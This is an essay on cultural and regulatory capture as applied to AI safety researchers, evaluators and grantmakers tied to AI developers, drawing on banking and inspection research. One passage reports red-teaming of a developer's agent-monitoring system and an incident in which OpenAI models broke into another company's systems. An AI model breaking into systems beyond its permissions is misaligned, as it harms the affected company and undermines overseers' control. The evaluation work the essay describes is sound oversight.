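# Cultural capture and AI safety researchers' ties to AI developers

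## What is regulatory capture, and which people and organisations are in question?

Regulatory capture happens when a body that ought to check an industry on the public's behalf comes to serve the industry instead. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to describe railway commissions, airline boards and, later, bank supervisors. Most of them attributed capture to material incentives, such as campaign money or a well-paid job after government. Cultural capture is a softer variant in which the people whose job is to check an industry come to favour it because of shared identity, status and personal relationships. The industry doesn't pay them, and they often don't notice its influence.

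Critics now make both charges against AI safety researchers, who work to find or reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Some work for the developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. Others work outside these companies, testing the models, funding safety research or advising governments.

Many of the researchers who evaluate AI companies share friends, funders and beliefs with them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and concluded that staff move freely among them. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman calls "ostensibly independent". Alexander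 (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a New Yorker report that Hedley proposed to OpenAI executives in 2017 that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. By this account, Hedley was worried about AI when he joined OpenAI and still worried when he left. His career record alone is about as consistent with honest conviction as with capture.

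### Stigler's theory

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler, an economist, treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can lawfully coerce people and companies can't, so an industry can use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. He expected industries to prefer barriers against rivals over cash subsidies, because new companies would enter the industry to share the cash. His main example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although a cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry.

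Stigler argues that voters put up with this because each of them has little at stake. A quota brings large gains to a few firms and spreads its cost over millions of buyers, who each lose little. Learning about the quota takes time, and a vote for a representative covers hundreds of issues at once, so most people have little reason to make the effort. The firms, meanwhile, can offer a political party the votes and resources it needs. A representative who turns down ten industries will face ten campaigns for a more obliging successor, and cannot win office on the support of people who only mildly object to what those industries want. A retrospective in ProMarket (2021) traces part of this reasoning to Mancur Olson, who had studied why groups fail to act together even when all their members would gain. A compact group of producers overcomes that problem more easily than a scattered public does.

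Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He found that in the early 1930s American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks competed hardest with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay an alternative explanation: states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They add that within about a decade of the article the United States had removed much of its regulation of airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, which is hard to explain if industries control the rules that govern them. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although nearly everyone who writes about capture cites it.

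The same imbalance of stakes exists in AI, where a handful of developers have a great deal to gain or lose from the rules, while the public's interest is spread across many people. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast technical change, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulators all make capture more likely, and AI has all three.

In Stigler's theory, officials respond to rewards regardless of what they believe. He compared criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, and held that preaching to the commissioners was useless while their rewards stayed the same. The theory therefore does not cover a researcher who gains nothing from a developer but goes easy on it anyway.

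### Carpenter and Moss's definition

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, people commonly blamed "capture" for almost any regulator's failure. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought the charge was being made too easily and proposed a stricter definition. Under their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own "intent and action", "consistently or repeatedly" turns regulation from serving the public to serving the industry, whether in the wording of the rules or in the way officials apply them.

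There must be a repeated shift. One lenient ruling is not a pattern.

The shift must harm the public interest, so the critic has to say what the public interest was, specifically enough that others could refute it. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld as a benchmark. This works fairly well for drugs or banks, but AI has few such laws so far. As a result, a critic usually has to defend a personal view of how much risk is acceptable before arguing that capture has occurred.

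The industry must benefit. This is often the easiest condition to meet, and Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars have too often stopped there.

Finally, the industry must have intended the shift and acted to bring it about. Firms can benefit from a rule through coincidence, official error or bureaucratic drift, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit them too. Showing that an industry had a motive is not enough either. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because as it got older it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer predicted.

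Olney was describing something very like cultural capture, which is hard to reconcile with the condition of intent. Carpenter and Moss make no exception for it. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and results from firms' deliberate efforts. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, Wallach reports that James Kwak, the legal scholar who named cultural capture, accepts that influence through identity, status and relationships may fail this test. So a friendship that no company planned would fall outside the definition, even if it softened all of a researcher's judgements.

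Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new law and agency. It is weak when industry influence reduces the good that regulation does but still leaves the public better off than it would be without regulation. Because the test is harm to the public, an agency could act wholly for the industry and still count as weakly captured if the public benefited overall. Carpenter's example of weak capture is the regulation of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration. By analogy, an evaluator that finds real flaws in a developer's safeguards but words its report too gently would be weakly captured, and closing it down would leave the public worse off.

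Scholars also distinguish types of capture by what the industry gains. In Stigler's account, industries seek rules that keep rivals out. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules or enforcement weakened. People accuse AI developers of both. Alexander is replying to the first accusation, that the companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will let only a few large firms build it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts, who mostly feared weak regulation or none. In 15 of the interviews, the expert named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and in 7 the expert named cultural capture through status. The interviews can show what well-placed people worry about, but not how often it happens.

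Wang (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a piece in the student-run Stanford Review. Wang alleges that a network of donors, researchers and politicians planned to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. Carpenter and Moss accept that activists as well as firms can capture regulation. But accusing activists of capture requires the same proof as accusing firms, and showing that like-minded people worked together falls well short of that.

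Much writing on AI uses "capture" more loosely. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorts reported conduct into 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and counts 249 instances in 100 articles about European AI legislation and three international AI summits. This is a useful record of reported industry influence, but it does not show in each case that the public lost or that a company intended it to. Wallach worries that using "capture" this way lets people attack their opponents' motives without showing that a policy is bad.

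### The people in question

Safety staff at AI developers study how models misbehave, test them before release and build safeguards. They depend on their employer for salary, access to the models and permission to publish, and often for shares. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned to commercial products.

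Outside evaluators are organisations that test models or review safety claims and are independent of the developers. Above all, they need access. Until recently they mostly tested models from outside, through an interface, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases of evaluators working inside a developer. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved.

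Both visits needed the company's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who pays and what the public can read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that an evaluator that wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to be lenient about the current one. The law is beginning to change this. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A California law of September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation, but doesn't require developers to use them.

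Grantmakers fund safety research and many of the evaluators. They rely on developers for information, and in some cases their donors' wealth depends on how AI companies perform. The leading grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, which has put $336 million into AI safety research according to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies listing their shares.

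Coefficient Giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history, dates the movement's formal start to the launch of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012, when it publicly promoted giving to proven charities for the global poor. The movement became an early and large source of money and staff for AI safety. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that it has since grown too close to the AI companies. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, observes that many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. This makes membership hard to count.

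Staff of government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and advise ministers and officials. They rely on developers for expertise and for access to models. According to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, governments cannot match private pay, and some of the knowledge they need may exist only among people closely involved in building advanced models. Borrowing staff from companies provides that expertise but also creates a revolving door, with people moving between government and the companies.

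Advocacy groups campaign for laws or for a slowdown in AI development. They need the least from developers, mainly disclosure of what the companies are doing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares them to the "Baptists" in an old theory of regulation. In that theory, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, while bootleggers support it because they profit from it. If the comparison is right, an industry can profit from sincere campaigners without having changed their minds.

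### Rival explanations of agreement

At least five things could lead someone in one of these groups to agree with a developer that its safeguards are good enough to release a new model.

- Material capture: pay, shares, funding or the hope of a job gives the researcher an interest in agreeing.
- Cultural capture: the developer's staff are the researcher's friends, peers or admired seniors, and their view has become the researcher's own.
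- Selection: the people who join a developer, or whom it hires or funds, are those who agreed with it already.
- Shared evidence: both sides looked at the same facts and reached the same conclusion.
- Inside information: access showed the researcher something that outsiders cannot see, and it was a good reason to change their mind.

Selection and shared evidence are forms of convergence, meaning agreement that the ties did not cause. More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Joe Carlsmith spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy, where his team investigated the hypotheses "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He then took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its model Claude. He plainly took AI risk seriously before he joined, so selection explains that part of his agreement with Anthropic.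 It doesn't establish whether the job has since changed his opinion of the company.

The same gap limits the best evidence for convergence. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10% or more. That makes it hard to believe that developers created the fear. But a captured researcher would misjudge the company's conduct, and the survey doesn't test for that, since someone can share a developer's fears and still think the developer reckless.

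Material capture does not require bad faith. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that funding has captured an organisation once it weakens the organisation's capacity to publish findings that would hurt the funder, whether or not any such finding has come up. This standard is much easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's, since it requires neither intent nor an actual shift.

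Inside information is the most awkward of the five because it changes the researcher's view, and should. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have as much access as a developer's senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because some risks can't be seen from outside. Kalkar and colleagues think the same embedded arrangements could lead to capture. An evaluator who spends three weeks in a company's offices may learn facts and make friends there, and both may influence the final report.

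## How can an industry win people over without paying them?

For two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American agencies gave banks most of what they asked for, although few officials seem to have thought they were selling favours. James Kwak (2014) tried to explain why the agencies did this in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, beginning with a dispute over late fees.

### Smiley v. Citibank

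Barbara Smiley, a Californian, held two credit cards from Citibank, which ran its card business from South Dakota. The bank charged her $15 on one card for each month her minimum payment was more than 25 days late. South Dakota allowed such fees. In 1992 Smiley sued on behalf of herself and other Californian cardholders, arguing that the fees were illegal under California law. An 1864 federal law lets a national bank charge out-of-state customers whatever "interest" its home state permits, so the case depended on whether a late fee is interest.

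While the case was still in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that counted credit card late fees as interest. It proposed the rule in March 1995 and adopted it in February 1996. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported Citibank. That June, in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the bank. The justices considered only whether the OCC's reading of the law was reasonable, and thought it irrelevant that lawsuits, including Smiley's, had prompted the rule. In Kwak's view, the Court allowed an agency to write a rule that would sway a pending case in favour of a company it supervised.

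The OCC has a better defence than this suggests. A California trial court had dismissed Smiley's claim before the agency proposed its rule, and the state's supreme court had ruled for Citibank before the agency adopted it. The OCC also maintained that the rule matched its earlier letters. Baxter adds in *Understanding Regulatory Capture* that Congress set up the OCC in 1863 mainly to build a national banking system, and that promoting national banks is still part of its implicit mandate. An official could therefore favour banks as part of the job, without having been captured.

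A single case proves little, and Kwak relies more on a pattern across several. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business. Four agencies relaxed the rules on how much capital banks had to hold against complex financial products. In 2003, the OCC proposed to override more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the proposal, but the OCC kept its core.

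Kwak doesn't think deregulation as a whole was clearly against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time. Several of these policies helped to cause the crisis, which makes them look like capture in hindsight, but he points out that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. The officials also had respectable arguments. For instance, a bank that can charge late payers a high fee has less need to raise everyone's interest rate. Kwak does find some conduct hard to excuse, such as a regulator's decision to let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital to look healthier than it was.

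Kwak later told ProMarket that regulators "probably sincerely believed" they were doing right. If so, bribes and future jobs don't explain enough of their behaviour. But if they were weighing arguments on the merits, it is odd that their mistakes so consistently favoured the banks. Both standard accounts treat regulators as rational, pursuing either their own gain or a considered view of the public good. Kwak suggests that regulators also adopt beliefs for reasons unrelated to the merits, and he focuses on identity, status and relationships.

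### Identity

People are more willing to accept a position from someone they see as one of their own. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with "minimal groups". Researchers divide strangers at random or by some trivial trait, which gives them no rational reason to care about the groups, and then have them play games for money. In one experiment that Kwak describes, participants gave more to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. In another, they trusted their own group's members more and behaved more honourably towards them.

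He adds an idea from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, that people get satisfaction from behaving as they think someone like them should. So how a regulator sees her job can affect which arguments appeal to her. Suppose one official thinks of herself as a steward of efficient markets and another as a defender of ordinary people against large companies. Both may want consumers to be better off, but the steward will find the banks' argument about late fees more appealing.

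Banks had two advantages in winning over their regulators. One was the revolving door. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak points out that, even leaving aside the lure of future jobs, this made regulators and lobbyists the same people at different stages of their careers. The other advantage was that few people became bank regulators in order to protect consumers, because no federal agency had consumer protection as its main task until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. When staff setting up the bureau visited a large financial company, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the company's regular regulator.

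Identity can also work against an industry. People tend to join the Environmental Protection Agency because they want to protect the environment, and scholars often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured.

### Status

People defer to and copy those they look up to, even on subjects unrelated to the source of the prestige. Kwak mentions a society in which the best turtle hunters are listened to more on public affairs.

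In Kwak's main experimental example, researchers gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars". The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Stars received better offers, even though the researchers had in effect awarded the title at random. Perhaps the other players thought that people who are good at quizzes deserve more, or are more likely to refuse a poor offer. Kwak replies that status in one area would still be affecting behaviour in another. In related experiments, high-status players did better in a market even when everyone could see that their status was due to chance.

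Offering someone more money doesn't mean adopting his opinions, so research on imitation is more relevant to the theory. In an experiment on charitable giving, low-status participants tended to copy high-status donors who gave first, while high-status participants were less likely to copy low-status donors. According to anthropological work that Kwak cites, status has the most influence where people find it hard to learn for themselves.

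Wall Street had wealth, glamour and academic backing. At its peak, finance took 40 per cent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. By the 1990s financial economics had become a branch of applied mathematics, and its champions included several Nobel laureates. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had little practical testing, but famous economists supported them, and many officials could not follow the mathematics. Kwak concedes that academic endorsement may be a fair guide to whether a theory is correct. This makes status the hardest of his mechanisms to condemn, because prestigious people often do have real knowledge and deferring to experts is usually sensible.

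### Relationships

People care what others think of them, especially others they see often, so they find it harder to do something that would hurt those people. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, whom the US Treasury invited to meet senior officials in 2009. The only material benefit he was offered was cookies, but he was flattered, came away more sympathetic to the officials, and concluded that the meeting had corrupted him a little.

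A study of supermarket cashiers provides firmer evidence. A cashier's productivity depended on the productivity of the colleagues immediately behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared among cashiers whose shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak infers that cashiers responded to the opinion of people who could see them and whom they would meet again.

Regulators are in a similar position, since they deal with the same lawyers and lobbyists year after year. Financial regulators shared far more of their social lives with the industry than with consumer groups, although consumer groups can watch them too and this pressure needn't, in principle, favour anyone. Banks also had the staff to meet regulators regularly. Broad coalitions can attract attention while Congress debates a bill, but most of them cannot visit an agency month after month about the details. In early 2011 the chairman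 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said that his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, and that probably more than 90 per cent were with large institutions or corporations. On Kwak's account, the compact interest groups in Stigler's theory also find it easier to befriend regulators.

### One regulator and one lawyer

To show how the mechanisms differ, Kwak imagines himself as an agency employee meeting a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. Three things make her easier for him to believe. They went to the same law school, so he may think of her as part of his own group. She earns several times his salary, so he may look up to her. Their children may attend the same school, which puts the parents in the same social network.

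Now suppose he identifies strongly as a civil servant and regards the bank as the other side. The lawyer no longer benefits from a shared identity, but he still sees her at school and would prefer not to fall out with her. A lawyer he had never met, with a background unlike his, might also impress him by reputation alone. A longer ban on lobbying by former officials would weaken the sense of a shared career, but he and the first lawyer would still meet at their children's school.

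### When the effect should be strong

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators closely resemble the industry's representatives and have many social connections with them. It should also be stronger where the industry has high social or intellectual standing, or a social purpose that regulators can share, as mortgage lending had in wider home ownership. Technical complexity should strengthen it too, especially when it is unclear who would gain from each policy. Officials who lack the knowledge or time to check a claim will fall back on the trust and reputation of whoever made it.

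In the interview with ProMarket, he added that opposition matters. Technology companies faced opposition from telecommunications companies over net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all internet traffic alike. The housing boom had no comparable opponent. He still thought cultural capture was likely in technology, because people see it as the future and because it is so technical.

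These conditions suggest where to look, but they are loose. Kwak doesn't say how much of each is needed, and many respectable professions would meet most of them. He also recognises that friendship alone can't explain why regulators loosened the rules in the 1990s and 2000s in particular, since people have always favoured their friends. He points to changes such as the growing complexity of finance, the rise in lobbying since the 1970s and the widening gap between bankers' pay and officials' pay. He also attributes some of the deregulation to ordinary politics, since presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards had appointed people who already favoured it.

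### How it works alongside money

Cultural capture can make it more comfortable to act out of self-interest. An official who hopes to work for a bank one day but believes that banks harm consumers will feel some tension each time she sides with a bank. If she comes to think that free markets are good for consumers, the tension goes away and she can make the same decisions with a clear conscience. Kwak draws this argument from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit their actions.

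Kwak treats money and social influence partly as alternatives for an industry as a whole. Where bribes are legal, they are the simplest and surest method. As laws and public scrutiny make bribes and similar favours harder, prestige and personal ties become more important. An official with no financial link to a company may therefore still be under its influence, and strict rules on money may even encourage companies to rely on other methods. Such influence need not be planned. Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture was largely a side effect of lobbying, although he thought a trade association that read his chapter might well start arranging more social events.

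Kwak also thinks cultural capture is harder to undo. An official who sides with a company for money would change sides for more money. Someone who holds a view because admired people hold it may not know where the view came from, so more money won't change it, and he doubts that a good argument about the public interest will either. He offers no experiment to support this, and his later remarks count partly against it. By the time of the ProMarket interview, he suspected that cultural capture had become somewhat less common because the crash had embarrassed regulators and made people more cynical about finance, though he expected the memory of it to fade. The industry had lost much of its prestige, and it seems to have lost some of its influence over officials too, even though no rival had outbid the banks.

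### Information, cognitive and deep capture

Other writers have also proposed forms of capture that don't depend on money, and their terms are easy to confuse with Kwak's.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how companies can dominate an agency by overloading it with information. American law requires agencies to consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule and does almost nothing to limit the volume. Staff become overstretched, poorly funded groups can no longer follow the proceedings, and the participants with the most lawyers and technical experts are left in control. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even when officials are determined to resist, whereas cultural capture requires officials to adopt the company's point of view. The two can reinforce each other, because an official with too much to read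 is more likely to rely on people she trusts.

"Cognitive regulatory capture" is the economist Willem Buiter's phrase for what happens when officials absorb an industry's aims and its perception of reality "as if by osmosis", a description Kwak quotes. Buiter made the charge against the Federal Reserve in August 2008, in a 141-page paper for the annual Jackson Hole symposium, which one of the Fed's own regional banks hosts. The economist Alan Blinder responded with an equally forthright defence of the Fed, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008). Buiter's phrase describes a result that might come about through friendship, one-sided information or hearing a lot of good arguments. Identity, status and relationships are possible explanations.

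The broadest of these ideas is "deep capture", from the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon. They think business shapes the circumstances that guide people's conduct throughout society, and even the way people think. Baxter groups deep and cultural capture together as a closeness among elites who share backgrounds and talk mostly to one another, but this blurs a useful difference in how far each idea can be tested. Kwak's claim about cultural capture concerns particular officials and the people they deal with, so an investigator can find out who knew whom and compare officials with many ties to those with few. No such comparison is possible if business has shaped everyone's thinking.

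David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who read a draft of Kwak's chapter, objects in *Corralling Capture* (2013) that capture without a material motive begins to look like the marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others don't. He also finds little solid evidence for material capture. In principle, Kwak's mechanisms distinguish cultural capture from a fair contest of ideas, in which an argument should carry the same weight whoever makes it. If a regulator accepts an argument from a bank's lawyer but would have rejected it from a consumer advocate, something other than the argument persuaded her. Outside a laboratory, though, researchers can rarely observe the same official hearing the same argument from both, and Kwak admits that the effect is hard to prove.

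### From strangers in a laboratory to professionals

The experiments are good evidence about people in general but much weaker evidence about bank regulators. Most of them involve strangers playing for modest sums, with no duty to anyone outside the game. A regulator has training, colleagues, legal obligations and a written record to defend. Kwak himself cites two legal scholars who think that agency staff care mostly about their careers, the quality of their work and professional norms. Caring about quality and norms ought to give them some protection against industry influence.

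The experiments also don't directly measure what the theory claims. People may offer a quiz star a larger share without being any more willing to accept an industry's model of mortgage risk. The results on trust come closest to the theory, because a regulator often has to decide whose figures to believe. Kwak's claim about identity is fairly modest here. He allows that a sense of kinship may not directly change an official's view of the merits, but he expects it to change how far she trusts what the industry tells her.

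Two of Kwak's examples come from outside the laboratory. In the first, the Swiss army randomly assigned trainees on an officer course to platoons, and they came to trust members of their own platoon more than members of others. Because the assignment was random, prior similarity between platoon members can't explain the difference. These were real groups in professional training, although the researchers measured trust and not technical judgement. The second example is a study of cashiers doing their actual jobs, but it measured how productively they worked, not whether they favoured anyone. If anything, its results suggest that a regulator with demanding colleagues around her would become more diligent. Kwak also cites an experiment in which players behaved more aggressively in front of their own group and more deferentially in front of another. By analogy, a regulator might be tougher when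 her own agency is watching and softer in a bank's offices.

Laboratory experiments may understate the effect. If a label that someone received that morning changes how they divide money, years of shared experience with colleagues and friends might have a much larger effect. But professional norms push the other way, and Kwak gives the direction of the experimental results without their size, so we can't tell from his chapter which would prevail. The experiments make it unreasonable to assume that professionals are immune, but field studies of supervisors and economists matter more because the experiments can't show that friendship or prestige outweighed the evidence in any decision about banks.

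### Remedies

Officials have to talk to the companies they regulate, and Kwak points out that the relationships that make cultural capture possible also help information flow. Baxter goes further and calls some capture inevitable, and perhaps desirable, because bank supervision is hard to imagine without constant contact. He suggests rotating staff so that nobody grows too close to the firms they supervise.

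Several of Kwak's proposals involve rival groups in regulation. An agency can invite competing interests to negotiate a draft rule together, which makes its relationships with them more formal and more evenly spread. Under tripartism, a non-governmental organisation gets full access to the regulatory process and the right to enforce the rules itself when companies break them. Several organisations would compete for this role, to reduce the risk that the industry wins over the organisation as well as the agency. A government could also appoint an official advocate for consumers. The first two proposals need a rival group with enough money and patience to keep taking part, and Kwak found that finance lacked one.

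Outside review would put an agency's reasoning in front of people with different friends and loyalties, such as a central government office or a panel of academics. But Kwak himself gives an example of outside criticism failing. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chairman and a former Treasury secretary both criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy. Industries can influence academics too. Kwak told ProMarket that companies may influence them less through money than by providing data, which economists need for their research.

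An agency could also appoint devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view and make their colleagues defend it with evidence. Kwak cites an experiment in which people playing opponents in a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses of their own case. This removed their bias towards their own side and made it easier to settle. It is unclear whether this would work on a whole agency, and Kwak told ProMarket that he knew of no institution that had successfully restructured its decisions in this way.

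By then he had come to favour simpler laws that leave officials less discretion. If the law capped the size of banks, for example, a sympathetic regulator would have little room for leniency. But he conceded that the legislators who would have to write such a law are also prone to capture.

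## Has cultural capture been found in other professions?

Researchers have found professionals who identify with the industry they oversee and professional judgements that favour an industry, but they have seldom measured both in the same people. When two researchers did so with Australian nursing-home inspectors, the inspectors' attitudes explained little of how strictly they enforced the rules. The evidence from outside laboratory experiments is therefore partial, and self-interest or selection could also explain much of it.

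### Bank supervisors

In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tested Kwak's idea about identity on the staff of the two Dutch agencies that supervise financial companies. Both researchers worked for one of these agencies, the central bank. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone responsible for supervision and analysed 254 responses. The average respondent had worked in the financial sector for 4.9 years before joining the agency.

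Respondents rated six statements about the financial sector on a seven-point scale, such as whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult and whether they said "we" when talking about it. The average score was 3.2, below the midpoint, so the typical supervisor did not feel like a member of the industry. People with more years in finance identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so years in the industry account for about 3 per cent of the variation. Identification didn't fade after people left the industry for the agency, and in the researchers' regression it was slightly stronger among supervisors who had been at the agency longest.

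Veltrop and de Haan had more difficulty measuring whether identifying with the industry made supervisors worse at their jobs. The survey was anonymous, so they could not ask the supervisors' bosses and instead asked the supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The average guess was 6.1 out of 7. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported, and several respondents wouldn't report one.

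On its own, identification with the industry had almost no correlation with performance (−0.05). The main finding, a negative link of −0.17, appears only after the researchers adjust for how strongly each supervisor identified with the supervisory profession. The adjustment is reasonable. People who feel attached to one group tend to feel attached to others, and supervisors attached to their profession gave themselves better ratings, which could hide the harm done by attachment to the industry.

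The most useful result concerns professional identity, which the researchers measured with statements such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am". Identifying with the industry was linked to poorer self-reported performance among supervisors with a weak professional identity, but not among those with a strong one. Veltrop and de Haan point out that people's habits in answering questionnaires can create a false correlation between two answers but not an interaction like this one, which makes this result somewhat more reliable than the others. They recommend that agencies strengthen supervisors' professional identity through training courses and professional associations.

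The finding is still a correlation. A supervisor who is struggling may lose interest in the profession and think more fondly of banking. The survey also did not measure leniency, since someone can complete every assigned duty and still go easy on banks.

### Inspectors and analysts

Inspectors leave a record of their decisions, so researchers can compare what they believe with what they do. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found that "capture" was three separate attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Former senior managers from the industry tended to be less tough. The other two attitudes were more common among inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry, but not among those who had come from it. This conflicts with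 the Dutch survey, in which past employment in the industry was associated with identification. The finding about job hopes also suggests that identification may partly follow from self-interest, as Kwak's argument about cognitive dissonance would predict.

The inspectors' attitudes and job histories explained little about how toughly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait of certain people. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, which would make it softer even if nobody in it changed their mind.

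Restaurant inspections provide better evidence that familiarity affects conduct. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined Florida inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 per cent more violations than inspectors making their second visit. This could be due to a growing relationship with the owner, to new inspectors noticing things that earlier ones missed, or to restaurants learning what their usual inspector looks for. Rotating inspectors would help in any of these cases. Veltrop and de Haan doubt the value of rotation, but they base this on survey answers about identity, whereas the Florida data record what inspectors reported.

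Some of the most suggestive evidence involves affection for a place. A review of revolving-door research by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that analysts gave higher ratings to municipal bonds from their home state. Better local knowledge is a poor explanation, because analysts who still lived in the state were harsher than those who had moved away. Kimberly Cornaggia thinks people remember home fondly. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a similar pattern among American patent examiners, who were 10 per cent more likely to grant patents to companies near their old college, but Wollmann interprets it as favouritism towards places where examiners might like to work. Both explanations fit the data, but only fondness for a place would be a cultural influence.

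### Economists

Economists are a closer parallel to AI safety researchers, because they do research and mostly have no authority over the companies they study. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, argues that the same influences that capture regulators should capture economists too, because economists want jobs and consulting work, they need data that companies hold, and many of them admire successful business leaders. He tested this on research about executive pay, which economists disagree about.

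Zingales took the 150 most-downloaded papers on executive compensation from SSRN, an online archive, so that journal editors had no say in the selection. He dropped a few literature surveys, which left 144 papers. From the abstracts, he judged that 15 per cent defended current levels of pay or described them as too low, 21 per cent described them as too high, and the rest took no side. He also recorded whether each paper favoured tying pay more or less closely to performance, and counted "more" as pro-business. That choice is debatable, since shareholders who distrust managers often favour closer ties between pay and performance too.

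He reports that the three leading economics journals in his sample favoured papers that defended executive pay. However, his figures imply that these journals published only three of the 144 papers, of which two defended pay levels and none criticised them. Among papers published outside the kinds of journal he examined, about 12 per cent defended pay and 18 per cent criticised it. If 18 per cent of papers are critical, a random set of three would include no critical paper more than half the time. Two defences out of three are less likely to be due to chance, but the result would disappear if just one abstract were classified differently. Finance journals and law reviews together published 33 of the papers and showed no significant lean.

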